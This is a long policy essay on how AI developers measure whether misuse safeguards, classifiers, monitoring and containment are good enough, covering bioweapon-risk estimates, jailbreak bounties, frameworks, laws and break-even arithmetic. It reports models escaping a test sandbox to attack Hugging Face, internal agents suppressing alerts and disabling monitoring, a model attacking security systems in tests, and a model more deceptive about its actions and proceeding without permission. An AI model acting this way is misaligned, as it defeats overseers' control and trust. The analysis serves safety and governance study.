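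Anthropic admits that it is hard to infer the risk of real attacks from such results. It doesn't know how skilled the attackers would be, it has to test on stand-ins for the dangerous tasks, and experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain from laboratory work. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that assessments that count on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who successfully carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. If they are right, the argument for ASL-2 models is weaker than it looks, and little else would stop an attacker, since the main safeguard on these models is refusal training.

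For ASL-3 models, the uncertainty is instead about the safeguards. Anthropic reserves the expensive uplift trials for models below the frontier, where it still has to choose a tier, so the February figures come from Opus 4 and not from the more capable Opus 4.6. This is a sensible way to spend money on testing, but it means that nobody has a comparable measurement of what the strongest model would do without safeguards. Even if safeguards prevent 90% of the harm, the amount that remains is therefore unknown.

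### A standard without a number

In May 2025, Anthropic had to decide for the first time how good its safeguards needed to be. Its policy required protections robust to persistent misuse but did not define "robust". Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that the company could not set a precise target because the possibility of AI helping someone obtain a biological or chemical weapon was "not yet empirically established", and there were no solid real-world statistics from which to calculate the risk. The company therefore could not make confident quantitative statements about the expected harm.

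Anthropic adopted a qualitative standard that required it to identify the most salient and likely paths by which AI could help individuals obtain and use biological or chemical weapons, and to put significant obstacles in those paths. It rejected stricter readings that would have required it to guard against every path or make its safeguards completely effective. It defined harm as the increase over what an attacker could have done with the tools of 2023.

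The reasoning is candid, and a standard of perfection would have been useless. But "significant obstacles" puts no upper limit on u, since an obstacle could double an attacker's effort or multiply it by a hundred. Unlikely paths also add to residual risk, even when the standard lets a developer neglect them. These gaps mattered less while Anthropic only had to show that it met the standard. In February 2026, however, it used much the same case to rate residual risk as "very low but not negligible", which is a claim about how large the risk is.

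*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which Anthropic cites in the February report, estimates the risk using a simple model based on historical cases, expert judgement and base rates. In one scenario, the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza rises by 10 percentage points because of AI, which also helps them plan an attack. The annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year.

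Those 12,000 deaths would be multiplied by the unmitigated fraction, u. As an illustration, a u of 0.1 would leave 1,200 expected deaths a year and a u of 0.5 would leave 6,000. The estimate is conditional on a capability that no trial has established, so Anthropic had good reason not to adopt it as a forecast. But a developer can make a conditional estimate without claiming to know the actual risk, and readers could then see how effective the safeguards would have to be to support the verdict.

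### What counts as a failure

Anthropic judges which weaknesses matter by the kind of help an attacker needs. It expects that making a biological weapon would take months and that a non-expert would need substantial guidance throughout, with dozens of queries over weeks or longer.

On this assumption, the most worrying jailbreaks are universal, meaning the same method works across most questions in the dangerous domain, and preserve the model's capabilities, so the answers stay detailed and correct. A trick that works once or produces garbled answers would not be enough for a long project. The bug bounty follows the same logic, with participants trying to get informative answers to eight harmful questions. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, compared with a maximum of $26,000 in May 2025.

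Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks that anyone can find with an internet search. Many already circulate for models that have only refusal training, so the company thinks the threat would be very significant without classifier guards. From May 2025 to February 2026, it learned of no publicly known universal jailbreak for its guarded models. Its contractors also searched private online spaces and found none, though Anthropic says it is hard to tell whether none existed or the contractors failed to gain access. Paid hackers and outside testers found some. The company had fixed all but the most recent, though this took longer than it had hoped.

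The closest figure to a measure of safeguard performance in the weapons argument is Anthropic's 2025 expectation that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on at most 1 day in every 5 to 10. The value of that protection depends almost entirely on the assumption that attackers need sustained help. An attacker who needs advice on most days for months would usually be blocked, but one who needs a single good session can wait for a day when a jailbreak works. If that happens on 1 day in 10 and the days are independent (a simplification), the chance of at least one such day within a month is 96%.

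(Even the attacker with a long project might save up his questions for the open days. That would work badly if each question depended on the result of the last experiment, and fairly well if it didn't.)

Anthropic recognises that the assumption could be wrong, since a non-expert might get a detailed plan in one session and then carry it out alone. In 2025 the company provisionally left such threats out of its main analysis. In February it argued that the safeguards would still reduce the risk meaningfully, because the classifiers aim to block brief requests as well as long ones and many jailbreaks appear to make the model's answers worse. But it was less confident about this case and described its testing of the degraded answers as limited.

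thezvi agrees that sustained help is more dangerous than a single exchange but thinks a single exchange could still matter a great deal. An attacker may be stuck on only one or a few particular problems, and one conversation might solve them. Anthropic's uplift trial gives this objection some support. The participants had only two days, and access to Opus 4 more than doubled their average score. But what they produced was a plan, and every plan in the Opus 4 group contained critical failures, so the trial can't tell us whether a short period of help would be enough to build anything.

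If an attacker needs only brief help, u is larger even if the classifiers perform no worse. Jailbreaks that work briefly become serious failures, a repair that takes a week may come too late, and a short classifier outage gives the attacker an opportunity.

### Exemptions and monitoring

An attacker may not need a jailbreak. In February Anthropic also considered attackers who steal the model weights, use an unguarded copy that someone else stole and released, or ask seemingly harmless questions whose answers add up to dangerous help. It judged each of these routes unlikely. The company itself keeps another route open by exempting customers with a legitimate need from its classifier guards.

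The exemptions could cover many users. One major life sciences company could use up to 10,000. Claude Gov, a version for the American government, had no fixed limit on exempt users, but they had to hold a Secret or Top Secret clearance, as millions of people do, and work on isolated government networks. A few hundred other users also had exemptions.

For users exempt from the classifiers, protection consists of vetting, refusal training and whatever monitoring remains. That may be adequate for a cleared official on an isolated network, but it depends on how good the vetting is, which tests of the classifiers can't measure. Anthropic considered it "unlikely, though not implausible" that a dishonest customer, or someone who stole a customer's access key, would abuse an exemption. In November 2025 it began to exempt individual employees of large organisations instead of everyone in them. It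 expected to grant more exemptions over time.

Anthropic also cut back a safeguard that could have helped measure how well the others worked. In May 2025, the company planned to use offline monitoring to find jailbreaks in real use and perhaps to measure how often people discovered them. By February it had "de-emphasized" this monitoring because the results were not actionable enough to be a priority. It may have had good operational reasons, such as too many alerts that led nowhere. But Anthropic's belief that effective jailbreaks are rare then relies less on its own traffic and more on bounty hunters and internet searches, even though a careful attacker would not report a private jailbreak to the bounty programme or post it on a forum.

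### Eleven months without the guards

The most serious known failure was the absence of blocking classifiers from all traffic on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with its models and rate the answers. It did not involve jailbreaks. The Next Web gives the fullest account of the company's August 2026 disclosure. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms during the eleven months the classifiers were missing, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

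The cause was a flag meant for internal use that turned off both blocking and logging, so nothing the classifiers might have caught reached a reviewer. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors had no screening that would have stopped even an unsophisticated attacker. Anthropic concluded that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

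In February Anthropic described regular tests that sent the same prompts to Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service to check that each blocked the same content. These tests could not detect gaps on a platform that nobody had thought to include, and the company now says its February report did not consider the feedback platforms as a risk surface. It also wrote in February that a classifier outage that let harmful questions through would be somewhat like having a universal jailbreak in circulation, though worse. It expected such outages to be rare, but the contractors had by then been without the classifiers for about nine months.

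Afterwards Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every human turn from the affected period for harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

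This is decent evidence that nothing terrible happened, but it has gaps. The review's reliability depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed, and the review was least thorough for red-teaming transcripts, where an attacker could most easily have hidden. Anthropic thought a red-teaming job would have given an attacker the necessary access, and red-teamers routinely ask dangerous questions. If the sample of 30 came from the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts, a single malicious transcript among them had only about an 8% chance of being sampled.

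Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That reason again depends on the assumption that a person would need sustained help. If one session can be enough, short conversations are much less reassuring, and a contractor could in any case have held many of them over several months.

The company nevertheless changed its February rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low", which *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* calls a "quiet retroactive downgrade". The change reflected new knowledge of where the safeguards had been running, not new findings about the models' capabilities or how many people want such weapons. This is about as close as published evidence comes to showing that the rating depended on the estimate of u, since correcting the estimate changed the rating. The correction was right even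 though no harm had been discovered, because risk concerns what could have happened while the safeguards were off.

Part of the change may also reflect uncertainty about undiscovered gaps. Anthropic says the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it does not know about, and thezvi considers this exactly the right worry. He adds that if someone claimed to have bypassed the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had avoided them entirely, without a jailbreak. Clubic reports that the rating was "low but not negligible" as of August.

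A separate failure on the same platforms shows that such gaps occur. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For roughly two weeks, these models included Claude Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. However, Anthropic learned about it from an outside tip, after the route had been open for several weeks.

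### From lone attackers to expert teams

Novel weapons could do far more damage than Covid-19. For now, Anthropic expects any attempt to come from a programme with moderate resources and expert members. In February it considered Opus 4.6 unable to help such a programme, and it mentioned classifier guards only as a possible future measure against this threat.

By August that argument had weakened. Anthropic accepted that its models might give significant uplift to the relevant attackers, but it had also changed the threshold for stricter requirements from models that could "significantly help" with novel weapons to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. It judged that its models did not meet the new threshold. thezvi calls substitution a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that scenario. Anthropic later reached the same conclusion about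 Claude Mythos 5.1, and MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* examines that conclusion using the public evidence.

Reliance on safeguards grew at about the same time. The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026) quotes a threat report that Anthropic published in September. Older models such as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 were well below the capability needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, so their safeguards mostly aimed to stop novices from recreating known weapons. Anthropic writes that "we cannot make that same assurance" about today's models. Newer models such as Claude Fable 5 therefore restrict a wide range of biological research questions that have both good and harmful uses.

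A safeguard failure can also be harder to recognize when the user is a skilled researcher. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* describes a scientist who used Claude in May while preparing a grant application for research on altering a mosquito-borne virus. Such research can help develop vaccines, but Anthropic found signs that the work was for a military research body. In the biological cases reported, users had hidden their purpose, and Anthropic often couldn't tell weapons work from medicine. It blocked the activity and banned the accounts. None of these cases involved the newest Fable or Mythos-class models.

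To block a novice's request for help with a known weapon, a safeguard mostly has to recognise forbidden content. An expert's request may contain only ordinary science, and the harm depends on who is asking and why. A classifier that sees only the conversation has little evidence of either, and the expert may not need a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's broad restrictions avoid this problem by blocking legitimate researchers too, which creates pressure for more exemptions.

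### The numbers for novel weapons

Thezvi's commentary on the August report sets out Anthropic's numerical estimates for novel weapons. For a catastrophe to happen, someone must try to develop such a weapon and succeed, and the weapon must then be used, deliberately or by accident. Anthropic gives a range of probabilities for each of these three steps, and multiplying the ranges gives the probability that one potential attacker causes a catastrophe.

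| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A given actor makes an attempt | 1% | 10% |
| The attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| Someone uses or releases the weapon, per decade | 5% | 20% |
| Product for one actor | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Anthropic's overall range, per decade | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 50 |

At both the low and high ends, the overall estimate is ten times the product of the probabilities for the three steps. This is consistent with about ten potential actors, each with the same chances. With ten actors at the high end, the exact probability of at least one catastrophe is 1.98% per decade (about 0.2% a year), so multiplying by ten is accurate enough.

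thezvi thinks these estimates are too low. Anthropic itself believes that secret weapons programmes probably exist, which sits awkwardly with a chance of at most 10% that a given actor makes an attempt. He also considers the chance of use far too low, particularly for accidents, and distrusts any argument that multiplies several unlikely steps until the answer looks small. The last complaint has force here because the steps may not be independent: a state willing to break international agreements to build such a weapon may also be more willing than most to use it.

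Even the published high estimate of 0.2% a year implies large expected damage. Anthropic writes that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as Covid-19 could mean expected damage of upwards of hundreds of billions of dollars. It expects a novel weapon to do at least ten times as much damage as Covid-19, so a 0.2% annual chance of such an attack would carry at least twice the expected damage of the 1% case.

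The calculation has no factor for safeguards. It doesn't separate out the help that AI gives either, although thezvi points out that the chance of success ought to depend on it. Suppose that an attempt succeeds with probability s₀ without AI and that an unguarded model would add Δs. If safeguards affect only this step, the probability becomes

s = s₀ + u × Δs

Safeguards on the model can reduce the second term but not the first. In an invented case, the overall risk per decade is 1 in 1,000 without AI and 2 in 1,000 with an unguarded model. A u of 0.5 lowers the risk with the model to 1.5 in 1,000, a u of 0.1 lowers it to 1.1 in 1,000, and perfect safeguards leave it at 1 in 1,000.

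Without an estimate of Δs, readers can't use the published range to work out how much Anthropic's models add to the danger or how much of that added danger its safeguards remove. The range also spans a factor of 400, while the difference between perfect safeguards and none in the invented case is only a factor of two.

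## What do other developers and the law require of safeguards?

Other developers also have to decide when safeguards are good enough for a dangerous model, and OpenAI has done so most publicly. In September 2026, it released a model that it considered capable of severe cyberattacks, arguing that the safeguards made the release acceptable. Two months earlier, models it was testing had escaped an environment it trusted to contain them. Neither OpenAI's rules nor the main laws on frontier models specify what share of the potential harm safeguards must prevent.

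### OpenAI's standard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two danger thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". For a model that reaches Critical, the safeguards must also meet this standard during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

The thresholds measure what a model can do, so they serve as a proxy for inherent risk. Once a model crosses one, the decision depends on residual risk. OpenAI estimates how likely severe harm is in deployment, using threat models that already include its safeguards. This is sensible to estimate, but it combines u with other factors in a single judgement. If OpenAI concludes that the remaining risk is small, a reader can't tell whether it thinks attackers are rare or its safeguards are strong.

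The framework also doesn't specify how small the risk has to be, so two people could agree on every estimate and still disagree about whether the risk is sufficiently minimised. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes much the same criticism, that the directions for misuse safeguards are fine but the level of assurance required is very unclear. OpenAI could state what estimated risk it is prepared to accept even if, as Anthropic said in 2025, nobody has the statistics for a precise target. The lack of statistics does make the risk hard to measure.

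The standard for safeguards depends heavily on who applies it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), the group reports to the company's leadership and to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

Safeguard requirements can also change in response to competitors. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. This is a marginal-risk argument, under which a careless rival could lead OpenAI to lower the protection it requires of itself.

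### When containment failed

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the two models being tested, one of them unreleased, got out of that environment and attacked Hugging Face.

Developers have good reason to run such tests without the usual safeguards, because they want to know what a model could do if nothing stopped it. But then the isolation has to prevent nearly all the harm by itself. In effect, OpenAI assumed that u was close to 0 inside the test environment, and the attack showed that this was wrong.

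OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says retrospective testing suggests that the safeguards on the company's public products would have prevented the incident. OpenAI also had monitors for its internal work, but *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that these concentrated on the uses it considered most dangerous and did not cover every training run or test in which a model had tools. If OpenAI is right, the incident resulted from a gap in coverage, like the missing classifiers on Anthropic's contractor platforms. The retrospective test deserves some caution, though, because the company already knew what the attack looked like when it ran the test.

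OpenAI then changed several decisions:

- It paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which work could resume.
- It paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August.
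- It redesigned the isolation so that a single compromised component should no longer be enough to reach the internet.
- It required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For its next model, Astra, it extended the requirement to every use with tools.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity being monitored. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A model could therefore continue for about an hour after the system flags the problem, which may be long enough to do something irreversible.

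OpenAI later built a faster way to intervene. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. A monitoring model can also trigger the halt. If the system breaks down, it blocks all requests from frontier research until it is working again. By contrast, the failure on Anthropic's contractor platforms let traffic continue for months without the classifiers.

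The new arrangements were soon tested. In September another research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until 1 October. Containment had failed again, but OpenAI says the monitor caught the failure, which is some evidence that a second safeguard can make up for a failure of the first. There is also evidence against relying on the monitors. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

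OpenAI says it has concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the responsible approach is now to train frontier models without live internet access, and that the company monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

### The decision to release Astra

While dealing with the incident, OpenAI was also preparing GPT-6 Astra, which had not been involved. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra had reached it. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. In expert-led tests, it had done this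 against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra was too weak to be dangerous, so the case for release had to rest on safeguards. It released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

The case covers misuse of the model by people and unauthorised actions by the model itself. Against misuse, OpenAI combines refusal training, classifiers, offline detection and stricter limits on accounts it considers higher risk. In its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share not refused fell by a factor of almost five. This is a large improvement in one safeguard, but OpenAI's claim is about whether all the safeguards together leave an acceptable risk, and it gave no figure for their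 combined effect.

OpenAI relies first on the model's dispositions to prevent unauthorised actions, and then on monitoring. It took the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face attack and checked whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did. In another test, Astra never tried to get round an automatic reviewer's rejection of an action it proposed.

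These results lower p, the chance that a harmful attempt happens at all, but not u. They are encouraging because they test the behaviour that had just caused trouble. But OpenAI knew which behaviour to train against, and a good score on a known failure may not carry over to a new one.

Good dispositions also may not carry over to the next model. Later in September OpenAI cancelled the release of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the new model was more deceptive about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. The cancellation shows that OpenAI will hold back a model that behaves badly, but it is less clear that the safety standard forced the decision. According to thezvi, chief executive Sam Altman treated it as a normal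 business decision, on the grounds that the model would not have been good for users.

OpenAI also restricted access to Astra. Most users would get a version with limited cyber capabilities. A small group of testers would get the advanced capabilities first, followed by members of Daybreak Blue, an access programme for defensive security work. This reduces the number of people who could misuse the strongest version, but preventing misuse by those who have access depends more on vetting, as it does for the customers whom Anthropic exempts from its classifiers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may mistakenly interrupt ordinary users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

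OpenAI announced that the safeguards were sufficient while a new round of attempts to break them was still under way. It also made this decision under a framework it had already decided to replace. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the planned revision on 18 August, and OpenAI said it needed an approach that extended beyond the current framework. The decision may still have been right, since the company had added many protections that the framework did not spell out. But the published test for the most dangerous model OpenAI had released remained "sufficiently minimized".

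### Extending the test to training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, goes further than the company's Preparedness Framework. It says structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about the risk, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star", so training runs do not yet have to meet it.

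The guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* include tamper-proof records of what agents do, live monitoring that can pause a run, and repeated attempts to break the sandbox using models from the training run itself. Under the guidelines, developers should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which such recognition blocks further work. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the deployment of the finished model.

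By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. The company relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it knows least about the model's dispositions, and gives more weight to alignment and system-level controls later. It says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, but does not specify how often this happens.

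*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) doubts that such reviews would stop a dangerous model. It argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Reviewers would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgement under strong commercial pressure, and companies might carry on as before with the reviewers' approval. The objection applies at least as strongly to the existing test, which also depends on judgement. A written case would at least give critics specific claims to challenge.

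### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Three other large developers published frameworks in 2025 that also make safeguards part of the decision to deploy. Companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each version.

| Developer and version | Where safeguards enter | Standard | Number? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 (under revision) | Before deployment at High; also during development at Critical | Risk of severe harm "sufficiently minimized" | No | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee |
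| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | When a model reaches a critical capability level | Mitigations bring the risk to an acceptable level | No | Corporate bodies such as the AGI Safety Council |
| Meta, February 2025 | Before release, if the model would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack | Mitigations reduce the risk from "high" to "moderate" | No | A leadership team |
| xAI, August 2025 | Before deployment | Limits on harmful answers and on dishonesty in tests | Yes | Designated staff are responsible for each risk |

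xAI is the exception in having numbers. Its model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons, and must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Numbers like these make it much easier to say whether a model has passed. They don't necessarily make the standard demanding, since a model that lied in 49% of the test cases would meet the second limit. They are also limits on test scores, and xAI does not say how much harm would remain if a model met them.

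The other three standards all require the company to judge that the remaining risk is acceptable, but let the company decide what "acceptable" means.

### What the law requires

A law can require a company to describe its safeguards without requiring it to show that they work. A company with weak safeguards can comply with such a law by describing them accurately. Showing that safeguards work requires evidence of how well they perform and a standard for how well they need to perform.

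California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, mainly requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how they apply mitigations, how they review whether those mitigations are adequate before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company, and how they use outside parties to assess effectiveness. Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The Act covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, but it does not specify what share of that harm safeguards must prevent.

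The duty to follow a published framework gives a company's own promises some legal force. This may discourage companies from including the numbers that would make their frameworks more informative, because a breach of a precise promise is easier to prove. For example, it would be easier to show that a developer had failed to block 95% of dangerous requests than that it had failed to minimise risk sufficiently.

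New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. The legislature first passed a version that would have banned deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban was closer to a standard for residual risk, but later amendments removed it and brought the Act closer to California's approach.

The European Union asks for more. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and following a voluntary Code of Practice is one way to comply. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, companies must test whether their mitigations work, including against people trying to get round them. The more a company's conclusion depends on a mitigation, the more thorough the test must be. This is the right principle because it puts the effort where an error would matter most. Companies must also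 explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that explanation. They may go ahead only if the risk is acceptable.

The Code comes much closer to requiring companies to show that their safeguards work, but it sets no common threshold, since each company defines its own criteria for acceptable risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign but is still subject to the AI Act.

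In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with the Californian law and the European Code, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The *Frontier Governance Framework* defines systemic risk to include severe harm from developing and storing models as well as from using them. Under that definition, the company's duties cover a test that goes wrong before release.

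California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, which he called one of 80 known incidents. CBS News reports that the suit alleges a public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that the company's safety promises were deceptive. It wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices.

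These are allegations, and OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The two claims match the two kinds of duty. The deception claim concerns how OpenAI described its safeguards, and the nuisance claim concerns whether they were good enough. If the nuisance claim succeeds, a court will have judged the adequacy of a frontier developer's safeguards without any statute setting a required level.

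For now, the American commitments that come closest to requiring proof that safeguards work are voluntary. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, OpenAI agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. California may eventually go further. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* describes state recommendations from November for baseline standards that the state would set, but these recommendations are not yet law.

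## How much does the conclusion change when the fraction changes?

Neither the developers nor the law specifies what share of the harm safeguards must prevent, so readers have to ask how wrong an estimate of that share could be before the conclusion changed. Some conclusions would hold even if the estimate were very wrong, while others would change if it were off by a few percentage points. Given numbers, simple arithmetic can distinguish the two. The values of p, H and u in this section are illustrative, and none comes from Anthropic.

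### Errors in one term and in the total

For a single type of harm, residual risk is proportional to u if p and H stay fixed, so doubling u doubles the risk.

Percentages of effectiveness are easy to misread because a one-point fall can have very different effects on the residual risk. A fall from 99% to 98% doubles the risk, because u (one minus effectiveness) goes from 0.01 to 0.02. A fall from 50% to 49% raises the risk by only 2%, because u goes from 0.50 to 0.51.

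For a given model, losing one percentage point of safeguard effectiveness adds the same expected harm whether the safeguards started at 99% or 50%. If the inherent risk is 100 expected deaths a year, the loss adds one expected death a year either way. But the added harm can differ greatly between models with the same residual risk. Suppose two models each have a residual risk of 1 expected death a year. The first has an inherent risk of 100 and safeguards that prevent 99% of the harm, and the second has an inherent risk of 2 and safeguards that prevent 50%. Losing a percentage point of effectiveness adds 1 expected death a year for the first model and 0.02 for the second. A developer with a dangerous model and excellent safeguards therefore needs to know their effectiveness much more precisely than a developer with a fairly harmless model and mediocre ones.

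With several types of harm, the total is

R = Σ pᵢHᵢuᵢ

If one fraction uᵢ changes by Δuᵢ, the total changes by pᵢHᵢΔuᵢ. Dividing by R gives the proportional change:

ΔR / R = (pᵢHᵢuᵢ / R) × (Δuᵢ / uᵢ)

The first bracket is that term's share of the total. If a term makes up half of the total risk, a 10% rise in its u raises the total by 5%.

Take the three types of misalignment from Anthropic's assessment, with harm in arbitrary units.

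| Type of misalignment | Inherent risk (p × H) | u | Residual risk | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 17% |
| Unknown, pervasive | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 50% |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 33% |
| Total | 4 | 0.15 overall | 0.6 | 100% |

Without safeguards the total would be 4, so the safeguards prevent 85% of the expected harm.

Pervasive misalignment accounts for half of the residual risk but only a quarter of the inherent risk. If every estimate of u might be wrong by a factor of two, the estimate for pervasive misalignment deserves the most scrutiny, because doubling it adds 0.3 to the total, compared with 0.2 for context-dependent misalignment and 0.1 for known misalignment. But if the developer can improve effectiveness by five percentage points against only one type, it should choose context-dependent misalignment, where the improvement removes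 0.1 units of harm, twice as much as for either of the others.

### What larger errors do

Someone who shares thezvi's doubts about Anthropic's ability to limit the harm from pervasive misalignment might set u for that risk at 0.9 instead of 0.3. The total then doubles to 1.2, and pervasive misalignment accounts for three quarters of it.

Now suppose that every u is 0.9, perhaps because the model has strong covert capabilities and one weakness defeats several safeguards at once. The total is then 3.6, which is six times the original estimate and only 10% below the risk with no safeguards.

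| Case | Known | Pervasive | Context-dependent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Original estimates | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Pervasive u is 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Every u is 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.6 |

Few people would think the last case likely. But give it a credence of just 10%, with the other 90% on the original estimates, and the expected total is

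0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 3.6 = 0.9

That is 1.5 times the original estimate, and 40% of the expected harm comes from the case this person considers unlikely.

### Break-even fractions

Estimating u is hard. It may be easier to work out how large u could be before the verdict changed, and then judge whether the true value could plausibly be that large. This is break-even analysis. With a single type of harm and a limit L on acceptable residual risk, the break-even fraction is

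u* = L / (p × H)

With several types, the others use up part of the limit first:

uᵢ* = (L − residual risk from the other types) / (pᵢHᵢ)

Here are the results for the worked example under two invented limits, changing one fraction at a time.

| Type of misalignment | Estimated u | Break-even u if the limit is 1 | Break-even u if the limit is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Unknown, pervasive | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
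| Unknown, context-dependent | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

With a limit of 1, the pervasive estimate has the highest break-even fraction but the least room for proportional error. The total reaches the limit if this estimate is too low by a factor of 2.3, compared with 3 for context-dependent misalignment and 5 for known misalignment. If all three estimates are too low by the same factor, a factor of 1.67 is enough. Errors in the same direction are quite likely when the same people make all the estimates from the same experience.

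With a limit of 2, two of the break-even fractions are above 1, which is the most u can be. If the safeguards against known misalignment failed completely, the total would still be only 1.5. If those against pervasive misalignment failed completely, it would be 1.3. But if both failed completely, the total would be 2.2, which is over the limit. An analyst who varies one input at a time could therefore conclude that neither estimate matters, even though the two together can put the total over the limit.

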